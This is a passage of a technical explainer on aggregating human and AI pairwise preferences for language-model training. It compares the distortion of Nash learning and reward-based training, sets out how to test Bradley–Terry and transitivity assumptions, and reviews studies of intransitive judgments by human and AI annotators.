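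Gölz and colleagues use populations like this to prove that, when each user gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

η / (4σ(η) − 2)

This limit rises with η, so the worst case gets worse as users become more reliable. Users make more mistakes when they care less, so their mistakes carry information about how much they care.

Asking each user more questions might lower the limit, though asking more users doesn't. In the example, users who choose A over one rival will usually choose it over another, and this pattern would identify A. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify how preferences are distributed. The developer must then use a method that tracks which labels came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues prove that the limit still applies to a large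 class of rules that includes Borda.

### Reward-based training and Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model so that people wouldn't prefer any other permitted model's responses to its own more than half the time. It does this without reducing the comparisons to one reward per response. If there is a Condorcet winner and no limit on how far the model can drift from its starting point, the model always produces that response. If the majorities form a cycle, it may mix several responses.

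Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible distortion. For two responses worth u and v to a user, the chance of choosing the first, minus one half, is at most

η(u/4 − cv), where c = (σ(η) − ½)/η

This bound is linear, so it also holds for average utilities. Nash learning wins at least half its comparisons against the model with the highest average utility. Its average utility divided by 4 must therefore be at least c times the highest average utility. This limits the distortion to at most 1/(4c), which equals the lower limit above.

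The proof for Borda uses a bound of this kind twice, so the guarantee is squared:

| η | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Without a limit on drift, reward-based training always produces the Borda winner, so the last column applies to it. Its true distortion may be lower than the bound. But Gölz and colleagues prove that with three or more responses, its distortion is always higher than Nash learning's, and at least about twice as high when η is large.

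The gap is much wider when the language model has to stay close to its starting point. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee relative to the best model within that limit, but the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with η. Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward model, has the same problem because it is equivalent to reward-based training in this analysis.

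To see how this happens, take η = 4.6 and the following utilities:

| Users | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.192 | 0.040 | 0.960 |

Suppose 98% of the responses that annotators see are C. A and B are then compared almost entirely with C. B beats C 4.9% of the time and A beats it 4.4% of the time, so B gets a higher reward than A, even though users choose A over B 69% of the time. This wouldn't matter if the language model could produce C, but suppose it starts out producing A and B equally often and C almost never. A limit on how far training can move the model may let it shift between A and B without making C common. The model then moves towards B, although A has 4.8 times B's average utility.

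This failure requires a large mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those the language model produces. A developer could create this mismatch by reusing comparisons of another model's responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when the two distributions match. If the developer chooses pairs in a correlated way, so that some responses are compared mostly with particular others, the distortion of reward-based training has no upper bound. They warn that this could affect Chatbot Arena, which uses Bradley–Terry scores and gives new and highly ranked models extra comparisons.

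### How much weight to give the worst case

Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on what counts as zero utility. Suppose we compress the utilities in the 19–81 example to run from 0.5 to 1 and double η. Every choice probability stays the same, but A is only 1.1 times as good as the other responses, while the guarantee for Nash learning weakens from 2.34 to 4.60. A developer therefore needs to decide what a utility of zero means before reading the bounds as predictions. They are more useful for comparing methods under the same assumptions.

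Losses on real ratings can also be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.28 under Nash learning and 1.08 under their method, which can give different groups different responses. Their guarantee approaches a distortion of one for a group whose members almost all share a favourite, provided the limit on drift allows the model to produce that favourite. The experiment suggests that some of the loss comes from giving everyone the same response, though four coffees are very different from open-ended text.

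The right remedy depends on which assumption fails:

| What is true | Effect of more labels | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators share a true ranking, and better responses have higher win rates | Bradley–Terry training finds the right order, but the gaps may be wrong | Use the rewards for best-of-n sampling, and check the gaps before training with a penalty |
| Annotators share a true ranking and are usually right on each pair, but a worse response can have a higher win rate | Bradley–Terry training becomes more certain of a wrong order | Use a majority-based rule such as Kemeny or Copeland |
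| Annotators have different utilities | The population's choice probabilities become precise, but average utility can remain unknown | Consider Nash learning, collect several labels from each person, or give different groups different responses |

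## Testing a noise model on comparison data

A developer can often use comparison data to find which of a noise model's assumptions fails. This requires a test set in which several annotators judge every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. A practical order is to test the Bradley–Terry model first and, if the data reject it, to test weaker assumptions until the data no longer reject them.

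### Four assumptions, from weakest to strongest

Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A also beats C at least half the time. The majorities then form a ranking, perhaps with ties. Under the same conditions, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and as B beats C. The third assumption is that a single strictly increasing link function maps reward gaps to probabilities for every pair, and the Bradley–Terry model adds that this function is logistic. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, set out how these assumptions nest. Each implies those above it in the table, so data that reject one also reject every stronger one.

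| Assumption | If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60%, then A beats C | Rejecting it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak transitivity | At least 50% of the time | A true ranking in which annotators judge every pair correctly at least half the time |
| Strong transitivity | At least 60% | Condorcet's model and every common link |
| Some common link | More than 60% | Any rewards whose gaps alone determine the probabilities |
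| Logistic link | 69% | Bradley–Terry, though another link may still fit |

The five annotators' shares satisfy weak but not strong transitivity. Y beats X 60% of the time and X always beats Z. Under strong transitivity, Y would then always beat Z, but Y beats Z only 60% of the time. Strong transitivity guarantees the condition from the last section under which counting wins gives the right order. If only weak transitivity holds, a majority-based rule is safer.

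If weak transitivity fails, either there is no true ranking or most annotators are wrong about at least one pair. This alone doesn't show that any individual annotator is inconsistent. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) also tests a mixture model, in which every choice follows some consistent ranking but the ranking can vary from one choice to the next. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the shares of choices that agree with each step can add up to at most 2. In a 60–40 cycle they add up to 1.8, so people with consistent but different rankings could produce it. In a 70–30 cycle they add up to 2.1, which no mixture of consistent rankings can produce.

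A test of whether any common link fits needs at least four responses, because three that satisfy strong transitivity almost always fit some link. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D. If A beats B 70% of the time and C beats D 60%, the gap from A to B must be larger than the gap from C to D. Adding the gap from B to C to both, A must be further above C than B is above D. If B beats D 80% of the time but A beats C only 75%, no link fits, although strong transitivity can still hold. Such data don't favour either Condorcet's model or a model with a link over the other. Condorcet's model gives every pair the same accuracy, so it satisfies strong transitivity but has no strictly increasing link.

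Link functions are hard to tell apart from comparison data. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 69.4% of the time, and Bradley–Terry predicts 69.2%. If both shares are 80%, the predictions are 95.4% and 94.1%. Even if the developer knew the two 80% shares exactly, it would take about 2,500 comparisons of A with C to have a good chance of distinguishing the models. A wrong choice matters less here, because both models give the same ranking when either is true and data are plentiful.

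### The likelihood-ratio test

The standard test of Bradley–Terry compares it with a model that has a free probability for every pair. The free model always fits at least as well, so what matters is how much better it fits. Let p be the observed share for a pair, q the fitted Bradley–Terry probability and n the number of comparisons. The statistic, summed over all pairs, is

G = 2 Σ n [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

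If Bradley–Terry is true and every pair has many comparisons, G approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 degrees of freedom, where m is the number of responses. This is the m(m − 1)/2 free probabilities minus Bradley–Terry's m − 1 reward differences, which gives one for three responses, three for four and 36 for ten. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026), whose tests are designed for comparisons with numerical outcomes, obtains the same number as the dimension of the cyclic part of the data, which is the number of independent ways in which gaps can fail to add up around a cycle.

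Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 60–40. Every response wins half of its comparisons, so Bradley–Terry gives all three the same reward and every pair a probability of 50%. With 100 comparisons per pair, each pair contributes

2 × 100 × (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8) = 4.03

and G is about 12.1. With one degree of freedom, a true Bradley–Terry model would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 12.1 about once in 2,000 times, so the developer can reject it.

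With ten comparisons per pair and the same shares, G is about 1.2. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, G would exceed that 27% of the time, so the developer has learned almost nothing about whether there is a cycle. If the true shares are 60–40, the developer needs about 65 comparisons per pair for an 80% chance of rejecting the model.

Pooling prompts can make up for having few comparisons per pair, since both G and the degrees of freedom add up across prompts. If 50 prompts each had such a cycle and ten comparisons per pair, the total G would average about 110, well above the 5% critical value of 67.5. With so few comparisons per pair, the developer should check the critical value by simulating labels from the fitted model. More responses per prompt also help. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) shows that the smallest detectable departure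 from Bradley–Terry shrinks as 1/√(mk) for m responses and k comparisons per pair, assuming that annotators compare every pair. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to any link the developer specifies.

With enough data, the test will also reject the model over trivial errors. A 51–49 cycle with 10,000 comparisons per pair gives the same G of about 12, although the responses are nearly tied. After a rejection, the developer should check how large the misfit is and whether a majority-based rule would choose a different response.

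Small samples often violate strong transitivity even when the true probabilities satisfy it, so tests have to allow for chance. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) take every three responses in Borda order and measure how far the first response's win rate against the third falls below the minimum that strong transitivity requires. They compare the average shortfall with the average in data simulated from a model that turns differences in Borda score into probabilities, without assuming a particular form for the function. An unusually large average is evidence against both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models.

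### Evidence that the majorities form a ranking

Most tests of weak transitivity assume that it holds and look for evidence against it. Failing to find any isn't evidence that it holds, because a small sample can easily miss a real cycle. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, instead takes the failure of weak transitivity as the null hypothesis, so rejecting that hypothesis is evidence that the majorities form a ranking.

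Three responses can form a cycle in two directions. For each direction, the test takes the pairs whose observed majority goes against that cycle, and gives each pair a score of

2n [p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))]

Each score measures how strongly the observed share p differs from an even split, and the sum of the scores around a cycle measures the evidence against that cycle. The test statistic is the smallest such sum over both directions and every set of three responses. At the 5% level, the developer can reject the null hypothesis if the statistic is above about 4.23. This critical value is the same for any number of responses, because the evidence has to rule out every possible cycle.

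Suppose separate annotators judge each pair and reproduce the shares from the five-annotator profile. The majorities would form a cycle if Z really beat Y, and the only evidence against this is Y's 60–40 majority. With 100 comparisons per pair, the test statistic is 4.03, slightly too small to rule out a cycle. With 110 it is 4.43, so the developer can conclude that the majorities form a ranking. The likelihood-ratio statistic for Bradley–Terry on the same data is about 73, so that model is clearly wrong. These results favour a majority-based rule.

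Toyoda's test requires the comparisons to be independent and every pair to be compared the same number of times. Toyoda leaves unequal and sparse designs, and a similar test for strong transitivity, to future work. Confirming weak transitivity gives no support to Bradley–Terry, which assumes much more.

A Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under two models, is another way to find positive evidence. Song and colleagues compare weak transitivity with a model that allows any probabilities. They treat a ratio above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive. However, the evidence for transitivity can't be substantial when a set has too few responses. If all possible probabilities are equally likely beforehand, three quarters of the possibilities for three responses satisfy weak transitivity,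 so the ratio can't exceed 4/3. The maximum is about 2.7 for four responses and 8.5 for five, the number in each of Song and colleagues' sets.

### What standard preference datasets leave untestable

Fang and colleagues describe the usual reward-model data as comparisons of two responses to the same prompt. Two responses leave no degrees of freedom to test the noise model, because some reward gap reproduces any split of preferences exactly. Adding prompts doesn't help, since each new pair can have its own gap.

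The same problem arises with more responses if the compared pairs contain no loop. Singh and Davidov prove that their statistics are then always zero. In the earlier example, A was compared only with D, and B only with C, so the compared pairs form a chain and Bradley–Terry fits them perfectly. The developer could check the model's estimate that B would beat A only by comparing A and B or closing the loop some other way.

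Most datasets also have only one label per pair, which would be a problem even with many responses per prompt. Suppose that all responses to a prompt are equally good and annotators choose at random, so Bradley–Terry is true. Now suppose that every annotator would choose the same winner for each pair, but coin tosses determined those winners. With many responses, this second case almost certainly contains cycles, so Bradley–Terry is false. With one label per pair, the data have the same distribution in both cases, because each pair has a random winner. A second label for the same pair would match the first half the time if annotators choose at random, and always if the winners are fixed. Rastogi and colleagues prove a similar limit for testing whether two sets of comparisons come from the same probabilities. If each set has at most one comparison per pair, no test works without further assumptions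 about those probabilities.

Even with unlimited anonymous labels, researchers can't identify the types of annotators who produced them, because different mixes of rankings can give the same share of votes for each response in every pair. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report that identifying types requires rankings of three or more responses. But Halpern and colleagues noted that linking two comparisons by the same annotator can be enough under some structural conditions.

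A forced choice also hides annotators who have no preference. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) calculate how many such annotators there could be if they choose at random. In a 60–40 split, up to 80% of the annotators could have no preference, with the other 20% all preferring the winner. A "no preference" option reveals the size of this group, and repeating questions to the same annotators reveals stable disagreement. The developer would need both methods to distinguish ties, random error and differences between people.

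### Order effects, wording and repeated annotators

A test can reject Bradley–Terry because of how the developer collected the labels. Suppose A, B and C are equally good, but annotators choose whichever response appears first 60% of the time. If A always appears first against B, B against C and C against A, the labels form the same 60–40 cycle as before. Showing each pair equally often in both orders removes the cycle. The developer can also add a constant to the model for the advantage of appearing first, as sports statisticians do for home advantage. The 2024 Makur and Singh test keeps the two orders separate, so it counts any order effect as a departure from Bradley–Terry even when the orders are balanced.

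Differences in wording can also create cycles, for example if the instructions emphasise accuracy for one pair, clarity for another and brevity for the third. Chawla and colleagues test language models as annotators. They present every pair in both orders and with four wordings, and give the options random labels. They then repeat the test within each combination of wording and order.

Several labels from one annotator don't count as independent evidence. Suppose ten annotators each judge every pair ten times and never change their answers. A 60–40 split then comes from six people against four, so the correct statistic for the cycle is 1.2, but treating all the labels as independent gives 12.1. Collecting whole rankings can cause the opposite error. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so if annotators rank three equally good responses at random, the statistic averages about a third of its proper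 value and the test rejects too rarely. Recruiting different annotators for each comparison avoids both problems. If that is too expensive, the developer can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling annotators instead of individual labels.

### Predicting held-out comparisons

The developer can also fit a noise model to some of the comparisons and use it to predict the rest. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the comparisons of A with B and B with C in the 60–40 cycle predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time, but A wins only 40%. The developer can also compare models directly on held-out data, as Chawla and colleagues do with a single Bradley–Terry model and a mixture of several, each with its own rewards.

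Unlike the likelihood-ratio test, checking a reward model's predictions can provide some evidence from ordinary preference datasets, because the model learns patterns that apply across prompts. The developer can group held-out comparisons by predicted probability and check how often annotators chose the predicted response in each group. If annotators choose at random 10% of the time, for example, they can't prefer any response more than 95% of the time, so predictions of 98% will be too confident. But predictions may also be wrong because the reward function is too restricted or there is too little training data, even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

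A wrong model can also give probabilities that are accurate on average. In the 60–40 cycle, Bradley–Terry predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer lists the two responses in random order, the first one wins half the time, so the predictions look perfect. A better measure is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual label. It would be 0.693 for Bradley–Terry and 0.673 for a model that predicted the true shares. To estimate those shares without assuming a noise model, the developer would again need repeated comparisons of the same pairs.

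## How well Bradley–Terry fits human and AI judgments

Repeated comparisons of the same pairs cost much less to collect from a language model than from people, so researchers can test AI annotators in much more detail. The results also have to be interpreted differently, because human labels usually come from many people, who may disagree even if each of them is consistent, whereas the AI studies below question one language model at a time.

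### Human choices in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a self-driving car should sacrifice when a collision is unavoidable. Chawla and colleagues used the scenarios with one person on each side. Each item combines a type of person, such as a child or an executive, with the state of the crossing signal. They kept 50 items and estimated how many different orderings of them underlie people's choices.

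To do this, they replaced the Bradley–Terry model with a mixture of several. Each ordering k has its own rewards rₖ and a weight πₖ. For every comparison, the mixture draws one ordering at random according to the weights. It then tosses a fair coin with probability αₖ, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = Σ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))]

The sum runs over the orderings, and σ is the logistic function. With one ordering and no coin tosses, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Chawla and colleagues allowed up to five orderings, with a prior that favours using only a few.

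Because the weights are unequal, they report an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ). This is one if a single ordering has all the weight, and five if five orderings share it equally. For the human choices it was 2.57. The ordering with the most weight (59%) tends to favor sparing children and pregnant women. The second (26%) favors sparing law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, over children and pregnant women. A third has the remaining 15%. One Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the choices would hide the conflict between the two main orderings.

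The weights are shares of comparisons, not of people. The mixture uses only the number of times each item beat each other item, so we can't tell from it whether a quarter of people hold the second ordering or most people follow it some of the time. The estimate of three orderings depends on assuming that each one follows the Bradley–Terry formula with some coin tosses added, because pairwise shares alone can't identify the mix of rankings behind them. Chawla and colleagues ran their transitivity tests and held-out predictions only on language models, so they don't report how much better the mixture predicts human choices.

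Moral dilemmas are also very different from the responses people usually compare. Chawla and colleagues drew another task from a collection of jokes, which could be used to test Bradley–Terry on human taste. The collection contains 4,030 jokes, each paired with 14 others, and five annotators judged each pair. Bradley–Terry has only 4,029 free reward differences to fit the 28,210 pairs, so a likelihood-ratio test of the model would have about 24,000 degrees of freedom.

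Berker and colleagues describe experiments at the 2014 and 2021 NeurIPS conferences in which two panels reviewed the same papers and disagreed about more than half of the accepted ones. The results show how noisy expert judgment is, but not which noise model fits. Bradley–Terry could explain the disagreement if many papers near the cut-off were about equally good. Condorcet's model could explain it if reviewers were barely better than chance on every pair. Checking whether the panels agreed much more often about papers far from the cut-off would help distinguish the two explanations.

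### Testing seven language models for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues gave seven open-weight language models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks have correct answers. They ask which US city has the larger population and which isotope has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier and whom to sacrifice in the Moral Machine. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, in both orders and with four wordings.

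The test compares the observed average shortfall from strong transitivity with the average shortfall in data simulated from a null model. In this model, the chance of winning depends only on the gap between two Borda scores. The fitted curve relating the gap to the chance of winning can have any shape that never falls and gives 50% when the scores are equal, so the null model is meant to cover any single ordering with any increasing link. Chawla and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with the same number of comparisons per pair.

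In nearly all cases, Bradley–Terry fit the real choices less well than the simulated ones. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. The gap between real and simulated choices remained when the researchers fixed the wording and the order of presentation, so pooling different prompts doesn't explain it.

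The excess varies widely. The table gives its median, in percentage points, over the eight combinations of wording and order. The half-life results cover six models.

| Task | Smallest excess shortfall | Largest excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.02 (Qwen 3.6 35B) | 6.3 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Jokes | 1.1 (Gemma 4 31B) | 5.8 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| Half-lives | 1.9 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 7.7 (OLMo 3 7B) |
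| Moral Machine | 2.6 (GPT-OSS 20B) | 9.2 (OLMo 3 7B) |

Qwen 3.6 exceeded the null model by only 0.02 points on city populations. A developer could treat those answers as coming from one ordering, even though the test rejects that hypothesis. OLMo 3, the smallest of the seven models, had the largest excess on every task. Its excess of 9.2 points on the Moral Machine is an average over all sets of three items, so some sets must be much worse.

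The null model uses gaps in Borda scores in place of gaps in rewards. Chawla and colleagues justify this with an approximation that works best when the rewards are close together, so the smallest excesses might come from the approximation.

Their measure can also miss violations because it takes each set of three items in Borda order. For the five annotators, this order is X, Y, Z. X always beats Z, so that win rate is already at its maximum and the measured shortfall is zero. In the majority order, Y, X, Z, the same win rates give a shortfall of 40 points. The measure therefore misses the violation in a case where Borda and the majority choose different winners.

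### Where several orderings help

Chawla and colleagues then fitted the mixture to each model's choices. These are the effective numbers of orderings, with an asterisk where the fitting algorithm converged poorly:

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
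| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

In nine of the 28 fits, one ordering has all or nearly all of the weight. At the other extreme, the values of 4.89 and 4.86 are close to the researchers' limit of five orderings. In simulations, the method recovered five known orderings less accurately than it recovered fewer orderings, so these two values are better read as "several" than as five.

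More orderings always allow a closer fit, so Chawla and colleagues also tested how well each model predicted comparisons it had not seen. They hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted each model to the rest, and repeated this for every fifth. The mixture usually predicted the hidden win rates at least as well as ordinary Bradley–Terry. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine. On jokes and city populations they were small or absent, although five of those fits had an effective number of orderings of about three or more. In those fits, the extra orderings describe the choices in the data but add little when predicting new pairs.

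The mixture also leaves some intransitivity unexplained. For OLMo 3 on half-lives, the fitted mixture has a single ordering, yet the excess shortfall is 7.7 points, among the largest in the study. A single ordering with an increasing link can produce a shortfall only by chance, so this one must have another cause. Different qualities might decide different comparisons, or errors might be correlated across comparisons. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish correlated errors from several orderings.

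On factual questions, the orderings contain mistakes about particular items. Denver is the 19th-largest US city, but two of DeepSeek-R1's orderings, with a combined weight of 41%, rank it third among the 50, while the dominant ordering puts it 41st. Asking the model more often would only estimate these wrong win rates more precisely.

If Bradley–Terry fits one AI model's judgments well, it may not fit those of a related model. Gemma 4 has a single ordering on the Moral Machine, which resembles the main human ordering (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 is from the same family, but its overall ranking is almost uncorrelated with Gemma 4's (0.06). A developer who upgrades an AI annotator should therefore test the new version separately.

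### Studies that found few cycles

Song and colleagues tested ten versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on gambles from experiments on whether people's choices are transitive. In one comparison, a model chose between a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of winning $4.75. They collected 60,000 choices and calculated 600 Bayes factors, half to test weak transitivity and half to test whether a mixture of consistent rankings could produce the choices.

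Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against the assumption they tested, one against weak transitivity and ten against the mixture. All 11 came from model versions fine-tuned for chat or instructions, seven of them from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The question's format may also have mattered, since six of the 11 came from prompts that gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

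This is compatible with the findings of Chawla and colleagues, who tested strong transitivity, rejected it almost every time, and attribute the violations to a mixture of consistent rankings.

Llama's good results are also weaker evidence of stable preferences than they appear, because Song and colleagues pooled the two orders of presentation. A model that always chose the first gamble would therefore have a 50% share in every pair. Its shares around any cycle of three would add up to 1.5, below the mixture test's limit of 2, so it would pass without comparing the gambles.

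Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which of two films they preferred. Each model made 20,000 comparisons among 200 films. The models produced fewer cycles than Bradley–Terry predicts. Cycles appeared in 3.8% to 12.7% of the sets of three films in which the model had compared every pair, while simulations from each model's fitted Bradley–Terry strengths produced 16.1% to 19.9%. Coin tosses would have produced 25%.

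Bradley–Terry was wrong here too, but this time it predicted more cycles than there were. One possible reason is that the AI models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from their answers. They repeated the same answer 96–100% of the time, whereas Bradley–Terry predicts nearly random choices between similarly rated films. Jee and Shaw call Bradley–Terry a conservative approximation. On held-out pairs, it predicted 69–83% of choices correctly, or 82–90% of the maximum they calculated from each AI model's consistency.

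The comparisons paired films of similar estimated strength more often than others. This makes them more informative if Bradley–Terry is roughly right, but it also means films faced different opponents. The Borda theorem doesn't cover that case, so the ranking depends more on the noise model. The rankings were still stable, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.93 between five separate runs.

The wording of the question had a much larger effect. Four of the models gave similar rankings when the prompt asked which film they preferred, which they liked more, or which was closer to their taste, with average correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When it asked which film to recommend to a general audience, the average correlations with those rankings fell to 0.26 to 0.31. A developer who mixed the two kinds of question would be combining two quite different orderings, even though each might fit a Bradley–Terry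 model fairly well.

Even a well-fitting model may have learned an ordering that the developer doesn't want. All eight models chose critically acclaimed but commercially obscure films over box-office successes without critical acclaim in 66–88% of direct comparisons. This preference was stronger in the larger model of each family. Tests of the noise model can't show whether users share it.

### Judgments of language-model responses

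Reward models learn from comparisons of responses, which are longer and more varied than film titles or city names. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for language models. They took the probability that the judge gave to each response and averaged it over both orders of presentation. For four sets of three competing models, they counted how many instructions produced an intransitive result:

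| Difference in quality between the three models | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Large between first and second, large between second and third | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large between first and second, small between second and third | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small between first and second, large between second and third | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small between first and second, small between second and third | 8.5% | 20.9% |

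GPT-3.5-Turbo's figures are not far below the 25% expected from coin tosses. On more than 96% of instructions, at least one of its three verdicts changed when the responses swapped places, so it was mostly reacting to their position. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to position, but it still produced some cycles when all three verdicts were the same in both orders.

GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were most often intransitive when the competing models were similar in quality. Xu and colleagues used the judge's probabilities, which can't form a cycle under Bradley–Terry, so Bradley–Terry is wrong for these responses. Cycles in single labels would not be evidence against it, because it predicts that such cycles are frequent when responses are nearly equal. In practice, a cycle among nearly tied responses does little harm.

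Xu and colleagues also tested the logistic link more directly by using the log-odds for two pairs to predict the third, as Bradley–Terry implies. They measured the error by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. The average was 0.11 to 0.14 for GPT-4-Turbo and about 0.26 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, so neither judge's verdicts on individual instructions followed the formula exactly.

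Averaging over instructions removed most of the problem. When GPT-4-Turbo compared 20 competing models, their average win rates contained no cycles among the 1,140 possible sets of three. Bradley–Terry's predictions still had smaller errors. GPT-4-Turbo, which was also one of the competitors, tied with GPT-4o at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the observed rate was 72%. An error this small might not matter for ranking models, but a reward model has to score individual responses, where the cycles don't average out.

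Errors of this size can still affect a leaderboard that compares every model with a single baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. No one could detect the problem from such a leaderboard alone, because its comparisons contain no loop.

They therefore recommend comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry to the results. Together with a correction for response length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human-based ranking from 95.0% to 96.4%. The improvement suggests that averaging over many opponents is better than relying on one. It doesn't support the logistic formula, because the Bradley–Terry ranking is the same as the Borda ranking when every pair is compared equally often.

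Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ELSPR* that 68% of the responses judged by Qwen2.5-Max belonged to cyclic groups. A group is cyclic if a chain of wins and ties leads from every response in it to every other, and at least one pair isn't tied. A verdict that changes with the order of presentation counts as a tie.

A few ties can make this measure very large. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that the first and last are tied. All seven then count as cyclic, because a chain leads from the first response down to the last and, through the tie, back to the first. Yet only one of the 21 verdicts conflicts with the ranking, and no three responses beat each other in a circle. The 68% can't be compared with the 4–8% that Xu and colleagues found for GPT-4-Turbo.

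Yu and colleagues also tried to remove the intransitivity. They ordered the responses in each cyclic group by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that contradicted this order, about a fifth of the data. They trained one small judge on the filtered verdicts and another on the full set. Filtering reduced the share of responses in cyclic groups from 64% to 51%, but agreement with human annotators rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%. The annotators in this benchmark agree with each other only about 66% of the time, which may have left little room for improvement.

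## Choosing another noise model, and the rule that comes with it

A developer whose tests reject Bradley–Terry can replace the model instead of making the data fit it by discarding verdicts until the rest form a ranking. Replacing the model usually changes the voting rule too. The right replacement depends on how Bradley–Terry failed to fit the data.

### Ties

Bradley–Terry allows only wins and losses, so annotators who see no difference between two responses can't say so. Rao and Kupper proposed an extension in 1967 in which annotators declare a tie whenever the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold η:

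P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b) − η)

The same formula with a and b exchanged gives the probability that b wins, and the rest is the probability of a tie. Davidson's model of 1970 instead puts the probabilities of a win for a, a win for b and a tie in the ratio

exp(r(a)) : exp(r(b)) : ν exp((r(a) + r(b))/2)

where ν controls how common ties are. In both models, ties become rarer as the gap grows.

If annotators compare every pair equally often, the rewards fitted under Davidson's model rank responses by two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss, a property that *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* also states. In the model's log-likelihood, each win for a adds r(a) and each tie adds half of r(a), apart from the term that makes the probabilities sum to one. At the best fit, a's fitted wins plus half its fitted ties therefore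 equal its observed wins plus half its observed ties. The fitted total against any opponent rises with a's reward, so the proof of the Borda theorem still works. Rao and Kupper's model has no such fixed system of points.

A "no preference" option can change the result for the five annotators. Two of them ranked X, Z, Y. If they had seen no difference between Z and Y and had been able to say so, X and Y would have tied at 14 points each, instead of X leading.

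Counting each tie as half a win in ordinary Bradley–Terry training gives the same ranking as Davidson's model on balanced data, but it shrinks the gaps between scores. If X beats Y 40% of the time, loses 20% and ties 40%, the half-win method gives a gap of ln(60/40) = 0.41, while Davidson's model gives ln(40/20) = 0.69. Discarding the ties also gives 0.69, so it doesn't distort the gaps on average if Davidson's model is true. If Rao and Kupper's model is true and equal responses tie half the time, discarding ties inflates a true gap of 1 to 1.47.

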